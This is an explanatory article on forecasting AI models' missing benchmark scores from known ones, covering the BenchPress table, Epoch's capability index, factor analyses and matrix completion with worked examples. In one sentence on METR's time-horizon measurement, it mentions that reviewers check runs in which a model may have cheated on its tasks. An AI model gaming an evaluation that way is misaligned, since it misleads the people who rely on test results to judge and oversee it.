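# Forecasting AI models' scores on evaluations they have not taken from the scores they already have

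## What is in a table of benchmark scores, and why is most of it empty?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and researchers use to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 hard science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and the score is the percentage the model resolves. Most benchmarks use percentages, but a few use other scales. Codeforces, a programming contest site, uses a chess-style rating, and the score on Vending-Bench 2 is the number of dollars in a simulated bank account at the end of the simulated year. "Evaluation" is the broader term for any such test.

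A table of benchmark scores has one row per model and one column per benchmark, with each model's score in the corresponding cell. Most cells are empty, even for frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time), because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. But scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so the known scores carry some information about the missing ones. Estimating missing scores from known ones differs from forecasting by training compute, which starts from the amount of computation used to train a model, and from methods for shortening a benchmark, which still run the model but on fewer of the benchmark's questions.

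### Building the table

In 2026, Microsoft Research released BenchPress, a public table of benchmark scores and a method for predicting its missing entries. To build the table, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*) started with a few prominent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model, they collected the developer's release post, the system card (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks), the technical report and the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. These documents usually include a few competitors' scores for comparison, so they collected the same documents for each competitor and repeated the process until they found no new models. They filled some of the remaining gaps from public leaderboards such as MathArena and ARC Prize.

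Sources often give different scores for the same cell. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the number in the release post if there is one. Otherwise they check the system card, technical report, Hugging Face page and leaderboards, in that order. They break ties by taking the newer number. Their sample record for GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, uses the 100 from OpenAI's release post and lists a 99 from a model card as an unused alternative.

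This order ranks developers' own reports above independent measurements, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that developers' numbers may be too favourable. It is hard to say how much of the table comes from developers. The paper states that roughly half of the values come from sources other than the model's own developer, but its breakdown of the final table attributes about four in five to developers' materials. Scores that one company publishes for a rival's model may explain part of the gap.

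A model can also run in several settings, such as with more or less reasoning effort, or with and without tools. BenchPress keeps one setting per model, usually the one the developer puts forward, and one column per family of near-identical benchmarks. Otherwise, the table would contain pairs of almost equal rows, and a predictor could copy scores from one to the other and look far more accurate than it is.

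The result is still very sparse, so a filter keeps only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least 8 models. It repeats until no more models or benchmarks are removed, because removing a benchmark can leave a model with fewer than 15 scores.

| BenchPress table | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Share of cells with a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, as collected | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
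| May 2026, duplicates merged | 181 | 304 | 4,177 | 7.6% |
| May 2026, filtered | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| August 2026, as collected | 283 | 712 | 8,713 | 4.3% |
| August 2026, filtered | 129 | 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% |

In May the filter removed 97 models, 171 benchmarks and 38% of the remaining scores. The released data set, *benchpress score matrix*, marks which benchmarks were kept. The removed benchmarks include two speech tests, a chemistry test whose only source is a ByteDance model card, and Expert-SWE, OpenAI's internal software engineering test. Accuracy figures from the filtered table therefore apply to well-reported models and fairly popular benchmarks. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos call theirs a practical balance. Raising the minimum to 16 models per benchmark would have left a 53-by-53 table with nearly half its cells full.

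Between May and August, the share of the table's cells with a score fell from 7.6% to 4.3%. The number of scores almost doubled, but the number of benchmarks more than doubled.

### Other collections

HELM, which Stanford researchers launched in 2022, is much denser because its operators run a common set of tests themselves. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos rebuilt its table under their own rules, they got 83 models by 207 benchmarks, with 9,776 scores filling 57% of the cells.

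Every Eval Ever is at the other extreme. This community repository converts results from papers, leaderboards and test logs into one format. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, count 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and more than 200,000 results. Those results would fill well under 1% of a full table. Evaluations are also spread very unevenly across developers, with five companies accounting for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems.

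The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a smaller set of scores, covering 59 benchmarks and 264 models, which it uses to calculate a single capability number for each model. The scores come from its own test runs, outside leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI excludes any model with fewer than four scores.

These collections handle conflicting scores differently. Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings, BenchPress chooses by the type of source, and Every Eval Ever stores all the conflicting values. The choice can make a large difference. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that gives the model the questions and grades its answers. Each cell is therefore a score that somebody reported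 under particular conditions, and forecasting it means predicting what would be reported under conditions like those.

### Why cells stay empty

The most obvious reason most cells are empty is that running benchmarks costs money. Agent benchmarks, in which the model works through a task in many steps with tools, cost the most. Ghosh, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, put one run of PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500. A run of GAIA, a test for general assistants, costs from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, filling 81 cells with one attempt each. Eight attempts per cell would have cost roughly $320,000. By April 2026 its operators had paused evaluations of new models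 to work on the reliability of the results.

Newer models can also cost more to test. One pass through the Intelligence Index, a bundle of several benchmarks, cost $9,940 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for its predecessor Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*. Using fewer questions saves less on agent benchmarks, which cost more to run. Ghosh and colleagues report that agent benchmarks can shrink only 2- to 3.5-fold while keeping almost the same ranking of models, compared with 100-fold or more for question-and-answer benchmarks.

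Time is a separate constraint. METR, a research group that tests AI models for risks from autonomous action, typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. This is METR's main measure, defined as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, such as 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first sets up access to the model and tries it on a small development set to choose suitable software and remove spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. These runs should take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and human reviewers have to check runs in which the model may have cheated.

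METR also has limited staff and skips some releases. In May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so even a completed run may not produce a usable score for a strong enough model.

Some tests are closed to outsiders. Only OpenAI can run Expert-SWE, and *AI Model Evaluations*, from the independent model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, lists a private test of long office tasks called AA-Briefcase. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data, but it can also prevent a test that both sides want. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rule would have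 exposed the private questions. METR likewise will run its private tasks on an open model only through a provider that retains no data.

Benchmarks also go out of use. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, from its index because the best models no longer differed enough on it, and replaced three other tests with newer versions. It still runs IFBench on new models, though some operators would stop. Errors can also lead to a replacement. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 40% or more, and uses the second version wherever a model has taken both. Each new version adds an empty column to the table, and older models may never get a score in it. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, stopped using the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 because version 5 covered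 only the newest models.

Finally, developers choose which scores to publish. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Qwen3.5 was released with 40 rows of language benchmarks and Kimi K2.5 with 43, each a small part of the 316 columns in the May table. The selection also changes over time, so newer and older models often have few benchmarks in common. Developers have little reason to publish weak results, so the scores that do appear can be skewed.

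### Three forecasting problems

These reasons leave behind different kinds of blanks, and it helps to keep three forecasting problems apart.

Some empty cells are gaps in a well-covered table, where the model has many other scores and many other models have taken the benchmark. In BenchPress's filtered May table, the average model has 31 scores and the average benchmark has scores for about 20 models, so a forecaster knows a fair amount about both. Cells that are empty because a run was too expensive, or because a developer left one line out of a report, are often of this kind.

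A new model's row is almost empty in the weeks after its release, even though the benchmarks in the columns are familiar. The forecaster can run a few cheap benchmarks and estimate the other scores from those results. But a new frontier model may be stronger than every model in the table, in which case the forecaster has to extrapolate beyond the range of the older scores.

A new benchmark may have few or no scores. If three models have taken it, their results give a rough idea of how hard it is. If none has, the forecaster has to estimate its difficulty from another source, such as a description of the tasks.

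Good results on gaps do not show that a method can handle a new model or a new benchmark.

### Measuring the error

To check a method, researchers hide scores they already know, let the method predict them, and compare. A hidden score of this kind is a held-out score. Suppose a method predicts five of them:

| Model | True score | Predicted score | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
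| A | 10 | 16 | 6 | 60.0% |
| B | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5.0% |
| C | 55 | 58 | 3 | 5.5% |
| D | 70 | 74 | 4 | 5.7% |
| E | 85 | 65 | 20 | 23.5% |

The absolute error is the distance in score points between the predicted and true scores. In order, the five errors are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20, so the median absolute error is 4 points. The mean is 7 because the error on model E is so large. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer medians because a few large errors would dominate a mean. But the median doesn't show how large those errors are, and would still be 4 if the prediction for E were off by 50 points.

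The percentage error is the absolute error divided by the true score, and its median here is 5.7%. The same absolute error produces a larger percentage error when the true score is low. For example, the prediction for model A is off by 6 points, which is 60% of the true score.

R-squared compares the method with the crude alternative of predicting the average true score for every model. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared distances between the true scores and their average. In the example, the average is 52 and the two sums are 465 and 3,330, so R-squared is 0.86. A perfect method scores 1, and a method only as accurate as the crude alternative scores 0.

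R-squared depends heavily on how far apart the true scores are. Suppose the five models had really scored 68, 70, 72, 74 and 76, and every prediction were off by 4 points. The median absolute error would again be 4, but R-squared would be −1, and guessing 72 for every model would have done better. When researchers pool easy and hard benchmarks, the scores spread so widely that R-squared can look high even for a method that just predicts each benchmark's average for every model.

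## Why would a few scores reveal the others?

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Correlation measures how closely models' scores on two benchmarks follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, all the scores lie on a rising line, so either score determines the other. At 0, a straight line predicts no better than the average does. The squared correlation is the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in one benchmark's scores that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. A correlation of 0.7 explains about half of the variance, and 0.97 explains about 94%.

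### Patterns in a table

With more than two benchmarks, it helps to look for patterns across the whole table. Suppose that models differ only in overall strength, and that one unit of strength adds 10 points on a science benchmark, 20 on a maths benchmark and 15 on a coding benchmark. A new model that scores 5 points above average in science must be 0.5 units stronger than average, so it should score 10 points above average in maths and 7.5 in coding. One pattern reproduces this table, so the table has rank 1, and one score is enough to calculate the other two.

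Now suppose models also differ in how much they lean towards coding, and one unit of lean adds 5 points in coding and subtracts 5 in maths. The table now has rank 2, because reproducing it takes two numbers per model and two per benchmark. The last three columns show points above or below the benchmark's average.

| Model | Strength | Coding lean | Science | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
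| A | 1 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +15 |
| B | 1 | 1 | +10 | +15 | +20 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −10 | −25 | −10 |
| D | 0.5 | −1 | +5 | +15 | +2.5 |

Models A and B have the same science score, but their maths and coding scores together distinguish them. Only a strength of 1 and a lean of 1 produce +15 in maths and +20 in coding, and that strength and lean give +10 in science. The same method would work with a hundred more benchmarks. If BenchPress's filtered May table followed two patterns exactly, an average for each benchmark and 434 other numbers would reproduce all 11,172 cells.

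Real scores contain noise, so a few patterns can only reproduce them approximately. Principal component analysis finds the pattern that accounts for the most variance, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. Two components explain 90% of the variance if rebuilding the table from them leaves squared errors that add up to 10% of the original total. Factor analysis, which psychologists use on human test scores, is similar, but it separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one. Researchers often call the patterns that either method finds "factors".

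### Early studies

People's test scores show this kind of overlap too. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed a general factor to explain the correlations.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. The factors correlated with one another, but models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), which is hard to explain if there is only one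 ability.

Twenty-nine models is a small sample for this method, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly. One standard measure of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better on small samples and found similar groups of tasks.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. All 12 of their tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human test-takers. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. (Zeng and Papailiopoulos quote this figure as 85%, but the paper reports 66%.) A weaker factor covered the tests of knowledge and reading.

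The choice of tests probably accounts for some of this. Nine of the 12 used questions from one benchmark, MMLU, and three of those nine, all tests of knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such a narrow set may have inflated the general factor.

### How many patterns does BenchPress need?

These studies mostly used small or older models and tables with few gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked how many patterns help to predict missing scores in a sparse table that includes frontier models. They hid some scores, predicted them with a standard completion method at rank 1, rank 2 and higher ranks, where the rank is the number of patterns allowed, and compared the errors. The median percentage error was lowest at rank 2, both for raw percentages and for logits, which spread out scores near 0 and 100. An extra pattern always lets the method fit the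 known scores more closely, but with few scores per model, the method soon starts to fit noise.

Closely related models in the table could have made the test too easy, since GPT-5.4's scores, for example, are a good guide to GPT-5.5's. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one's remaining scores separately, using the older models and two-thirds of the new model's own scores. With logits, rank 2 again had the lowest error. With raw percentages, ranks 1, 2 and 3 did about equally well, so the evidence for a second pattern depends partly on the scale.

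They also computed components from parts of the table with no gaps, so they didn't have to fill anything in. Two components explained more than 90% of the variance in every case. However, the number of components cannot exceed the number of benchmarks or the number of models minus one, so a small table can have only a few. The last column gives this limit.

| Benchmarks | Models | Variance explained by one component | Variance explained by two | Most components possible |
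|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 4 |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 6 |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 5 |

With six models, five components explain all the variation in scores, and the largest two would explain at least 40% of it even if the scores had no structure. The top row is better evidence because it has 42 models, but it covers only four benchmarks. I would not conclude from these sub-tables alone that two patterns are enough for 133 benchmarks. The hidden-score test is more direct evidence that they are.

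Small samples can also distort individual correlations. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the best single predictor of each benchmark among the others that shared at least five models with it. For the median benchmark, the best predictor had an absolute correlation of 0.97. GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of search agents, had a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had taken both. All five were frontier models, and the strongest ones overall tended to score highest on both benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the correlation reflects which models were in the sample and is not evidence of a meaningful link between the two tests.

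If only five models have taken both of two unrelated benchmarks, their scores will show a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, about 7% of the time by chance. Searching more than a hundred benchmarks for ones that correlate with a given benchmark is therefore likely to turn up some strong correlations that are due only to chance.

### Why the counts differ

Other tables need more patterns. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance in three of them. The count was 2 for 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, 6 for 263 text-embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers) on 56 tasks, and 8 for 118 models on 114 benchmarks merged from nine leaderboards.

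The mix of benchmarks probably explains much of this. MMLU's subjects all use multiple-choice questions, and Smola points out that results in closely related subjects, such as school and college chemistry, are correlated. The merged table covers a wider variety of tests. Eight is still a small number for 114 benchmarks, but a forecaster would need at least eight scores to estimate eight numbers for a new model. Smola also doubts that BenchPress has enough data to settle the question. He tested a version with 83 models and 49 benchmarks and concluded that too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate its correlations well.

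Correlations between benchmarks also depend on how much the models vary in strength. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's overall strength and a separate adjustment for that benchmark, and that the adjustments have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 5 points. If strength has a standard deviation of 20 points, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.94. If the table contains only close rivals, whose strength has a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between the same benchmarks falls to 0.5. BenchPress's table runs from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to GPT-5.5, so its correlations may be of little use for predicting how two frontier models differ.

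Researchers also count factors differently. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, points out that the number of factors depends on the counting rule as much as on the data, and cites a study that found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Smola's 90% threshold measures how well components summarise a table, while the hidden-score test measures how many patterns the available data can support for prediction. That number could rise as the table fills up. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that rank 2 is a property of their current table and may change with future releases.

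Once the table includes humans as well as models, one capability number per test-taker is not enough. Most people find the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI easy but score near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, gives each model a single number, which cannot produce both orderings, so researchers who wanted to compare humans with models built a version with four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

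The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version. But only 6% of the cells in its table had scores, and at first repeated runs produced different axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed an ordering of the human groups (for instance, that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill) and assumed that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some human groups differently. The legacy axis depends mainly on old benchmarks that nobody has run on frontier models, so the positions of recent models on it come from the assumptions.

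### What the first factor might be

The first component in BenchPress looks like general capability. All 133 benchmarks count towards it in the same direction, and ranking models by it gives nearly the same order as ranking them by average standardised score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated it after filling in missing scores with a rank-2 method, which could exaggerate the pattern. But when they used only reported scores, 131 of the 133 still correlated positively with it.

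Models may have a general ability that helps with every task, so that improving it improves their performance on all tasks at once. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham calls this the "deep" possibility. In the "contingent" alternative, the abilities are unrelated, but the scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers work on them all. Burnham notes that benchmark scores look about the same in both cases.

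Ilić and Gignac leave a similar question open, which is whether models show intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on, to see whether the scores still follow general capability. This is difficult for outsiders because they do not know what the training data contained.

Some of the first factor may also be an artefact of comparing old, weak models with new, strong ones. Zhu tested this on a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, using the 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. After Zhu removed the part of each score that the model's release date could predict, that share fell to 59.6%. The size of the drop is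 very uncertain (95% interval −5 to 33 percentage points). The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because their developers have improved them.

Zhu cites a similar exercise by Ryan Kearns, who adjusted scores on another leaderboard for model scale. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Most of the overlap remained in both studies, so a wide range of models probably inflates the first factor but doesn't fully explain it. Neither result distinguishes a real general ability from broad training, because two models released on the same day can differ in both.

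### What the second factor might be

Researchers agree less about the second factor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos think their second factor reflects domain, with coding and long-context benchmarks at one end and competition maths and agentic search at the other. They also cite work that relates it to how much a model was trained on the kind of task a benchmark measures.

Epoch AI's analysis points to the developer instead. Its first component explained about half of the variance, and its second was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components from random data. Models scored higher on the second component if they did well on agentic tasks, and lower if they did well on vision and advanced maths. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

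These explanations are compatible, because a company that concentrates on one domain will produce models that lean towards it. Four of the five models at the coding end of BenchPress's second component are also Claude models. But the two components differ, because agent benchmarks are on Claude's side in Epoch AI's data, while several of them are on the opposite side in BenchPress. Age may also affect the BenchPress component, since the maths end includes two competitions from 2026 and the Claude models at the other end came out in 2024 and 2025. I would treat any name for the second factor as provisional.

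### When two tests disagree

Zhu asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, as a group, measure anything that a general score misses. These benchmarks, which include GDPval, imitate paid professional work or work with tools. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and used two tests, which gave different answers.

A factor passes the structural test only if it is larger than nearly all the corresponding factors in random data of the same shape. On the original scores, the first factor's size was 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79, but the second's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor passed after the adjustment for release date as well. By this test, the economic benchmarks do not form a separate factor.

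Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other 11. Their average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. Three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better on average, so the extra information is not specifically economic.

The improvement appeared with linear prediction methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees, although the tree methods were less accurate on the economic benchmarks. The test also does not show how well academic benchmarks alone would predict economic ones, because when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors.

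The two results are compatible because, with only 96 rows, a pattern can be too weak to distinguish from random noise and still make predictions slightly better. The predictive test is more useful for filling in missing scores.

### What prediction needs

A forecaster does not have to decide what the factors are. In the example with strength and coding lean, describing each model by its maths and coding scores instead would give the same predicted science scores. Prediction requires that enough models have taken the same benchmarks to estimate the relationships between them, and that those relationships also hold for the new model.

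The interpretation matters for judging when the relationships might fail. If a single ability drives most scores, the relationships should hold even for models trained in quite different ways. If scores rise together because developers train for everything at once, a company that concentrates on one domain could produce a model that does not fit the pattern. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own domain. A forecast based on that index would then be too low on the benchmarks where the model is strongest.

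## How is a missing score calculated?

A good estimate of a missing score has to separate the strength of the model from the difficulty of the benchmark. The crudest method averages the model's other scores, so its estimate depends on which benchmarks the model has taken. If the model has taken only hard ones, the estimate for an easy one will be too low.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

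The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number, its capability, and gives each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, modelled the method on item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. With i for the model and j for the benchmark, the predicted score is

pᵢⱼ = σ(aⱼ(Cᵢ − Dⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

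Here pᵢⱼ is the predicted score as a fraction, Cᵢ is the model's capability, Dⱼ is the benchmark's difficulty, and aⱼ is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 0.5, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve is steepest there and flattens towards 0% and 100%.

The slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale:

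| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Now take three invented benchmarks whose difficulties and slopes are already known from older models:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope |
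|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 2 | 1.5 |

A new model scores 80% on A and 60% on B. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), reverses the sigmoid. The logit of 0.8 is 1.39, so the score on A implies a capability of 1.39. The logit of 0.6 is 0.41, and B has a difficulty of 1, so the score on B implies a capability of 1.41. No single capability fits both scores exactly, but a capability of about 1.40 has the smallest sum of squared errors, giving 80.2% on A and 59.9% on B. On the target, 1.5 × (1.40 − 2) is −0.90, and σ(−0.90) is 0.29, so the forecast is 29%.

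In practice, the difficulties and slopes are unknown too, so the fit has to find all the numbers together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to bring the predicted scores closer to the observed ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the quantity that an earlier version of the index minimised:

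Σ(predicted score − observed score)² + [0.1/(M + 2B − 2)] × [Σ(aⱼ² + Dⱼ²) + ΣCᵢ²]

The first sum covers all the known scores, M is the number of models, and B is the number of benchmarks. The remaining terms penalise large values, which makes the fit more stable where there are few scores. For 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the penalty's weight is only about 0.0004. Epoch AI still uses this formula to calculate separate capabilities for domains such as maths. It keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and refits only the models' capabilities, as in the example.

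The "− 2" is there because two of the numbers can be chosen arbitrarily. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

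A common scale allows comparisons between models that have taken none of the same benchmarks. If model P has taken only A and scored 80%, its capability is 1.39. If model Q has taken only the target and scored 50%, its capability is 2, so Q is the stronger model despite its lower score. The comparison depends on other models that connect A to the target. For example, a model with 80% on A and 60% on B shows that B is about 0.98 units harder than A, if both slopes are 1, and models that have taken both B and the target connect B to the target in the same way. Without such a chain, shifting P and A up or down together would not change any prediction, so the scores could not determine which model is stronger.

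The current index keeps the same curve but estimates a range of plausible values for each parameter. It treats an observed score as a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1. The distribution's mean is the predicted score p, and its standard deviation is 2sⱼ√(p(1 − p)), where sⱼ is the benchmark's noise level. The spread is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. A sampling program then draws 4,000 complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, with better-fitting sets drawn more often. Epoch AI reports a model's average capability across the draws, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

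A forecaster could put each of these sets through the formula to get a range for a missing score. The benchmark's noise would widen the range. If sⱼ were 0.1, a typical value in Epoch AI's starting assumptions, a forecast of 29% would have a standard deviation of about 9 points even if the capability, difficulty and slope were known exactly.

The method's main weakness is that one number cannot represent a model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues' formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate when most models score near zero, because the curve is almost flat there. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such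 benchmarks, which would make forecasts for stronger models too low.

### Adding a correction for each model

BenchPress accounts for these strengths and weaknesses. It first moves scores of exactly 0 or 100 slightly inwards to avoid infinite values, then replaces each percentage score with its logit. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. Ratings such as those on Codeforces have no ceiling, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos leave them unchanged.

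BenchPress then standardises each column by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 1 now means one standard deviation above the average of the models that took the benchmark. The prediction on this scale is

x̂ᵢⱼ = x̄ + (x̄ᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ⱼ − x̄) + uᵢ·vⱼ.

Here x̄ is the mean of all known values in the table, x̄ᵢ is the mean for model i, and x̄ⱼ is the mean for benchmark j. The two bracketed terms are the offsets for the model and the benchmark. The last term, uᵢ·vⱼ, is a correction for the particular pair of model and benchmark. It multiplies the model's two numbers, uᵢ, by the benchmark's matching two, vⱼ, and adds the results.

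Standardising sets the mean of every column to 0, so x̄ and x̄ⱼ are both 0. The formula then reduces to x̄ᵢ + uᵢ·vⱼ, the model's average standardised score plus the correction. BenchPress restores the benchmark's difficulty when it reverses the standardisation.

Suppose the three invented benchmarks are columns of such a table, and the logits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on A, −1 and 1 on B, and −3 and 1.5 on the target. The new model's standardised scores are then 1.39 on A and 1.41 on B, which average 1.40. Without a correction, its predicted logit on the target is −3 + 1.5 × 1.40 = −0.90, which is 29% again. The two methods agree because a column's standard deviation corresponds to the slope and its mean to the difficulty.

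To find the correction, BenchPress first calculates the residuals rᵢⱼ, the parts of the known standardised scores that the offsets do not explain. It then looks for the values of u and v that minimise

Σ(rᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² + λ(Σ|uᵢ|² + Σ|vⱼ|²).

The first sum again covers only known scores. |uᵢ|² is the sum of the squares of the model's two numbers, and |vⱼ|² is the same sum for the benchmark. The penalty weight λ is 0.1. Without the penalty, the method could give extreme numbers to a model with few scores to match the noise in those scores.

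Finding u and v at the same time is difficult because they multiply each other. If the benchmarks' numbers were known, though, each model's numbers would be the solution of a ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Alternating least squares makes use of this:

1. Start with random numbers for the benchmarks.
2. Hold them fixed and calculate each model's numbers from its own residuals: uᵢ = (Σvⱼvⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σrᵢⱼvⱼ. The sums cover the benchmarks that model i has taken, vⱼvⱼᵀ is the 2-by-2 table of products of the benchmark's two numbers, and I is the identity matrix.
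3. Hold the models' numbers fixed and calculate each benchmark's numbers from the residuals in its column: vⱼ = (Σuᵢuᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σrᵢⱼuᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

No step can increase the quantity being minimised, but the final result may depend on the random start, so BenchPress runs the procedure from 10 random starts and averages the completed tables.

With one number for each model and one for each benchmark, the formula in step 2 becomes u = Σrv/(Σv² + λ). Suppose the new model has also taken two coding benchmarks and a maths benchmark, and that the pattern separates coding from maths. A and B have a v of 0, so they don't affect u.

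| Benchmark | Residual r | Benchmark's number v | r × v | v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | +0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Coding 2 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Maths | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Total | 0 | | 0.68 | 1.25 |

The residuals add up to 0, so the model's average is still 1.40. Its number for the pattern is 0.68/(1.25 + 0.1), or 0.50, so it is relatively stronger at coding. If the target is also a coding benchmark, with a v of 0.53, the correction is 0.50 × 0.53, or about 0.27 standard deviations.

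BenchPress converts the result back to a score by multiplying by the column's standard deviation, adding the column's mean and applying the sigmoid. The correction becomes 0.27 × 1.5, or about +0.4 on the logit scale, which raises the logit from −0.90 to −0.50 and the forecast from 29% to 38%. The scores on A and B could not have produced this correction, because the model did about equally well on both.

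The penalty matters most when there are few scores. It reduces the model's number by 7% with all three scores, but would have reduced it by 22% with only the first coding score.

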